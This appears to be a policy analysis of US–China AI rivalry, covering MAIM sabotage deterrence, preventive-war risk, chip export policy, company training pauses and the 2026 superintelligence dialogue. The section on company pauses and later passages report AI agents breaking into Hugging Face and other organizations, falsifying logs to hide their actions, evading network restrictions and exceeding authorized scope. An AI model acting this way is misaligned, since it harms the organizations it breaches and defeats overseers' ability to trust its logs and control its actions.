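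Fear that the leader will lose control of its AI can also make the threat credible. In the earlier example, that fear lowers the value of second place from 0 to −30, which raises half the gap from 50 to 65. But the rival has to fear an AI that could defeat a foreign government, and a rival that doubts superintelligence is possible would not.

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. So even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, Chinese leaders might still attack if they don't believe it. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. A faster race would shorten that period, but it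 would also leave less time to correct mistakes.

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together these imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. His figures are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on what China believes. Halving the first estimate to 35% would lower the total to about 13%.

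Chinese leaders have so far shown little fear of being left powerless in their public statements, but Delaney expects them to become more worried over the next few years, and the 70% estimate accounts for this. If AI progress were very fast, China might not notice in time, and if it were slow, the United States might never gain an advantage worth attacking. MAIM fits best if the decisive stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

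### Who attacks whom

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war, a war that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. It concludes that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

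One reason may be that a country that already has AGI has better weapons and less to fear from retaliation. The historical cases in *Superintelligence Strategy* fit this finding better than MAIM. Russell's preventive war would have protected the American atomic monopoly, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. In both cases, the stronger side considered attacking a country that was catching up but did not do so.

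According to a passage quoted in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and also expect change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. These beliefs also make a pause look most dangerous, so strategists who hold them should take the risk of attack most seriously.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme on the likelihood of preventive war and Burdette and colleagues at the other. They add that a rival might not distinguish between an American company and the American government. When Google's AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievement as an extension of American power. A private project could therefore provoke an attack even if the American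 government had done nothing to invite one.

### How sabotage changes the cost of holding back

Whether sabotage encourages restraint depends on how reliably it works. In the RAND example where second place is worth nothing, a country's expected payoff is 50 if both hold back, 60 if it races alone, and 20 if it holds back while its rival races. Suppose the country that holds back can sabotage the one that races. If the sabotage succeeds, both return to an ordinary pace with an even chance of winning, and the racer loses 10 in wasted work. The saboteur loses 5 whether or not it succeeds.

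| Chance that sabotage works | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from holding back while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 60 | 20 |
| 20% | 56 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 42 | 42 |

If sabotage works nine times in ten, racing for the lead is worth less than mutual restraint, and a country that holds back alone ends up 8 worse off than under mutual restraint, rather than 30. Pausing would then be much less frightening even for a government that believed in a decisive advantage, because it could stop a rival that tried to exploit the pause. If sabotage works one time in five, the payoffs barely change, so a government that relied on it would be taking nearly the same risk as without it.

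The table leaves out the most tempting option, which is to sabotage the rival and keep racing. At 90%, a country that sabotaged a racing rival would expect a payoff of 53, provided the rival didn't respond in kind. Sabotage therefore favors restraint only if each country can sabotage the other. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, but that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself.

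If sabotage works only early, before a project has spread out, moved underground or built an AI that can defend it, the threat of sabotage can give the leader a reason to rush through the vulnerable stage rather than slow down, and to hide its progress. The rival has a reason to attack sooner and on weaker evidence, because sabotage may no longer work by the time the evidence is conclusive.

Iraq shows how an attack can drive a program into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government pursued nuclear weapons in secret and on a larger scale, and inspectors learned the extent of the program only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still argue about how much Iraq wanted a bomb before the raid. Fear of sabotage could likewise drive an AI program into hiding, which would make a later pause harder to verify.

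MAIM also conflicts with the advice to build a lead first. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want American laboratories to guard their models closely. Delaney notes that a government that preferred MAIM should stop short of the strongest security, so that rivals could see its work and interfere without using missiles. A government that preferred to race should harden its data centers and threaten severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe racing in this way as risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would preserve the hope of a decisive American victory, but that prospect would also give China the strongest reason to attack.

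### Riding out the transition

In Cold War planning, riding out an attack meant surviving it with enough forces left to respond. A country that could do this didn't need to launch its missiles at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the idea for their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026. According to RAND's summary, they think an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. They recommend resilience and countermeasures to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible. Mueller also helped write the RAND criticism of MAIM, so that criticism and the Rideout strategy aren't independent judgments.

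MAIM and Rideout both borrow from the Cold War, but MAIM would keep data centers vulnerable so that nobody could win, while Rideout would protect the industry and make it less important who wins. In the model, countermeasures that raised the value of second place from 0 to 60 would reduce the gain from successful sabotage from 50 to 20 and the first-mover term from 20 to 8. The United States would then have less reason to race or to attack a Chinese project. China would have less reason to attack an American project only if it were equally confident of surviving in second place, and American resilience alone would not give it that confidence.

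Although Frelinger and Mueller do not propose slowing AI down, their strategy would make a pause less risky. A country's defenses would keep working if its rival cheated, so it could accept less reliable inspections. But nobody knows which countermeasures would work against weapons that don't exist yet, and a government convinced that superintelligence would defeat all of them would see no reason to pay for them.

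To reduce China's fear, Patell and Guest propose that the United States try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Patell and Guest admit that the commitment problem makes such a promise very hard to believe if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Their case is stronger if China is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. Reassurance then only has to lower China's fear below the level at which it would risk a war, and only until China catches up.

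## Whether governments and laboratories act on the belief

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is credible only if the country making it fears coming second. Speeches are poor evidence of that fear, because officials also talk about winning to please voters, attract investment or impress the other side. Decisions that sacrifice money or goodwill are better evidence, and by the end of 2026 both governments had made enough of them to compare with their speeches.

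### What a convinced government would do

The early atomic age shows how governments behave when they think a weapon could give them a decisive advantage. The United States built factories and whole towns for the Manhattan Project and hid it from most of Congress. In 1946 Congress barred officials from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a Soviet crash program.

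A government that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage soon would treat the best models as military secrets, keep chips from its rival, direct the laboratories, and refuse any limit that might let the rival get ahead.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the best models as military secrets | Companies sell access to most of them abroad | Companies let anyone download many of them |
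| Keep chips from the rival, or buy every chip on offer | Licenses Nvidia's H200 and withholds better chips | Has ordered few H200s |
| Direct the laboratories | No known crash program | No known crash program |
| Refuse any limit on development | Yes | Has accepted none, but calls for human control |

Steps such as secrecy and chip controls are only weak evidence that a laboratory or government believes in a decisive AGI advantage, since secrecy also protects profits and chip controls also slow a rival's weapons research. Neglecting an easy step is stronger evidence that it does not hold the belief. Even that is inconclusive, because a government may be divided, or may believe in a decisive advantage but not expect AGI for fifteen years.

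### American chips and laboratories

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but much more powerful than the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell in China until then. Allowing these sales suggests that the US government was not acting on a belief that AGI would give a decisive advantage.

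Supporters of selling American AI chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. That is a reasonable strategy for a competition that lasts decades, but if a few months could decide the contest, the extra computing power China gains would matter more than Huawei's market share in 2030.

Reuters reported that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", though he gave no figure. Sales have been so small that the policy has probably done little to speed up Chinese AI. It is still evidence of what American leaders believe, because Washington offered the chips without knowing that China would buy so few.

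The administration has also tightened export controls. Under the rule it announced on November 16, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent them. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026), a news aggregator's account, adds that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt and that the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. The week before, Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Trump, asked about the divisions in his administration, said nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. Someone who expected to have won the AGI race by then could say the same, but the remark sounds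 more like an ordinary interest in selling older chips.

There is no public sign of the crash program that the USCC proposed. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science using the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Washington may see no need for more, since four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, more than fifteen times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. That would explain why the government doesn't pay for the race, but not why it lets companies guard the results with security that a major state could probably defeat.

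On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the US government wants "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific and is open to bargaining with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was speaking days before another Trump–Xi meeting and had reason to be polite, but even a favorable balance of power assumes a rival that can still resist.

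American policy fits the belief best where it refuses limits on AI. But in Shenzhen, Trump cited prosperity and growth as his reasons for rejecting global regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and called it almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. He could hold these views without believing that the first country to build AGI would rule the others.

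### Chinese money and open models

The Chinese government has spent heavily on catching up in chips. It gave the third phase of its national chip fund 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, while the national AI fund it set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). These are two of many channels, since provinces and state banks also invest, but the funds' relative sizes suggest that the government is preparing for a long competition.

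Chinese officials measure success largely by adoption. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (Global Times, 2026) quotes an industry ministry official as saying that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI. On October 16 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for practical applications to drive innovation. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" instead of one.

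The H200 is a better test because Beijing had to choose between more computing power now and a stronger chip industry later. If its leaders thought AGI would settle everything within two years, they would want every chip they could get. Instead, Chinese companies have bought few, apparently in part because Beijing wants them to use domestic chips. But these companies could also rent better chips abroad, which weakens the inference. The November rule, which makes renting harder, may show how much that mattered. If H200 orders now rise, the earlier lack of interest is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

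The open release of Chinese models is limited evidence that China's government does not expect AI to bring lasting control. These models trail the American frontier, so releasing them gives away little that the United States lacks, and it wins foreign users for companies that many customers would not trust to hold their data. The evidence would be much stronger if China took the lead and the open releases continued.

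### What the company pauses cost

American laboratories have also had to decide how much a delay matters. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

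Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31 that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI's next halt was broader. On September 20 an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then, the Press Trust of India reported, paused all other tool-using training, testing and operation of its most capable models. Eight days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

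Anthropic did pull ahead on one measure. On September 7 its best model and OpenAI's were tied at 53 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By the end of the month Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic released that model two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second halt, so it must have done nearly all the work beforehand. Anthropic had also paused some of its own training that summer. The halts don't seem to have hurt OpenAI's sales. Citing anonymous sources, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue rose from more than $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion at the end of September.

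No Chinese gain is visible either, but a gain of two weeks would be too small to detect, because estimates of the Chinese lag differ by several months depending on the models and tasks compared.

These pauses are a poor guide to the effects of a long one. Companies work on several models at once, so one that stops training can keep releasing models it has nearly finished. A year's halt would exhaust that supply, and customers and researchers who tolerated a two-week interruption might leave. Two weeks is also only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, whereas a year would use up all of it. Believers in a decisive advantage fear losing first place, and a pause would cause that only in its later months.

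The companies also chose when to stop. Each stopped after its own systems had misbehaved, when continuing was obviously dangerous and probably carried legal risks. Their leaders evidently didn't think that a few weeks would decide the future of the world, but few people think that. Nobody has yet tested whether a laboratory would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

### From Mythos to Shenzhen

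The same kind of alarm brought the two governments back to talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials in Washington and Beijing saw Anthropic's Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals. Such a model makes restraint more attractive by showing that AI is dangerous, but it also shows how valuable a lead could be. The Trump administration responded by seeking a channel of communication with China, which would not reduce the American lead.

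When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, their first such effort since the Geneva meeting of 2024. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials believe the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government trying to win the race to AGI could also want that insight.

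Rogue agents then gave the talks a more concrete subject. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for a hotline, because Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack if an American company's agents got into a Chinese hospital or power grid, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

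The first formal exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although they had already met in Geneva. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it in New York, according to a Chinese state television report. Both men manage economic relations, so AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs. That could make it easier to trade one for the other, but a trade dispute could also stop the safety talks.

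When Xi came to Washington later that month, both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel but wrote "AI" throughout, although CBS News reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. Neither passage mentions the size of training runs, the capability of models or the pace of development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

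The channel still needs rules. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that breaks into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and would send anything involving nuclear command straight to the two leaders.

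Bessent set out the American aims for the next round on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries' systems. Testing before release could delay a dangerous model, but each government would decide for itself what to do with the results.

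Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for closer coordination on AI risks and for human control, but did not mention the chip restrictions, which it had threatened two days earlier to respond to. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. This is weaker than the September wording, under which they had agreed to establish it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", which resembles Trump's remark about joint guardrails, but no published text defines them.

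The only specific result was the understanding on military decisions. Udinmwen notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations it covers and how much human involvement would be enough. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. The understanding also does not restrict that competition, since a country can keep officers in charge of its missiles while training models as fast as it can.

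On November 24 the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that the two governments had set the November round for the 27th, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

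As far as is publicly known, the two governments have agreed to talk, to work on a way of warning each other, and to keep people involved in military decisions, but have set no limit on AI development. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the talks, which somewhat supports the idea that a lead makes negotiation easier. But he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

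An incident channel could make a race slightly more attractive. In the RAND example where second place is worth 60, mutual restraint is stable because the shared risk of 10 is greater than the first-mover term of 8. If a hotline prevented a quarter of the expected harm, the risk would fall to 7.5 and racing would become the better choice whatever the rival did. A hotline would still be worth having, since fewer accidents are good in themselves. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo thinks the channel needs may be its most useful part for a future pause, because a government can't enforce a limit on laboratories whose accidents it never hears about.
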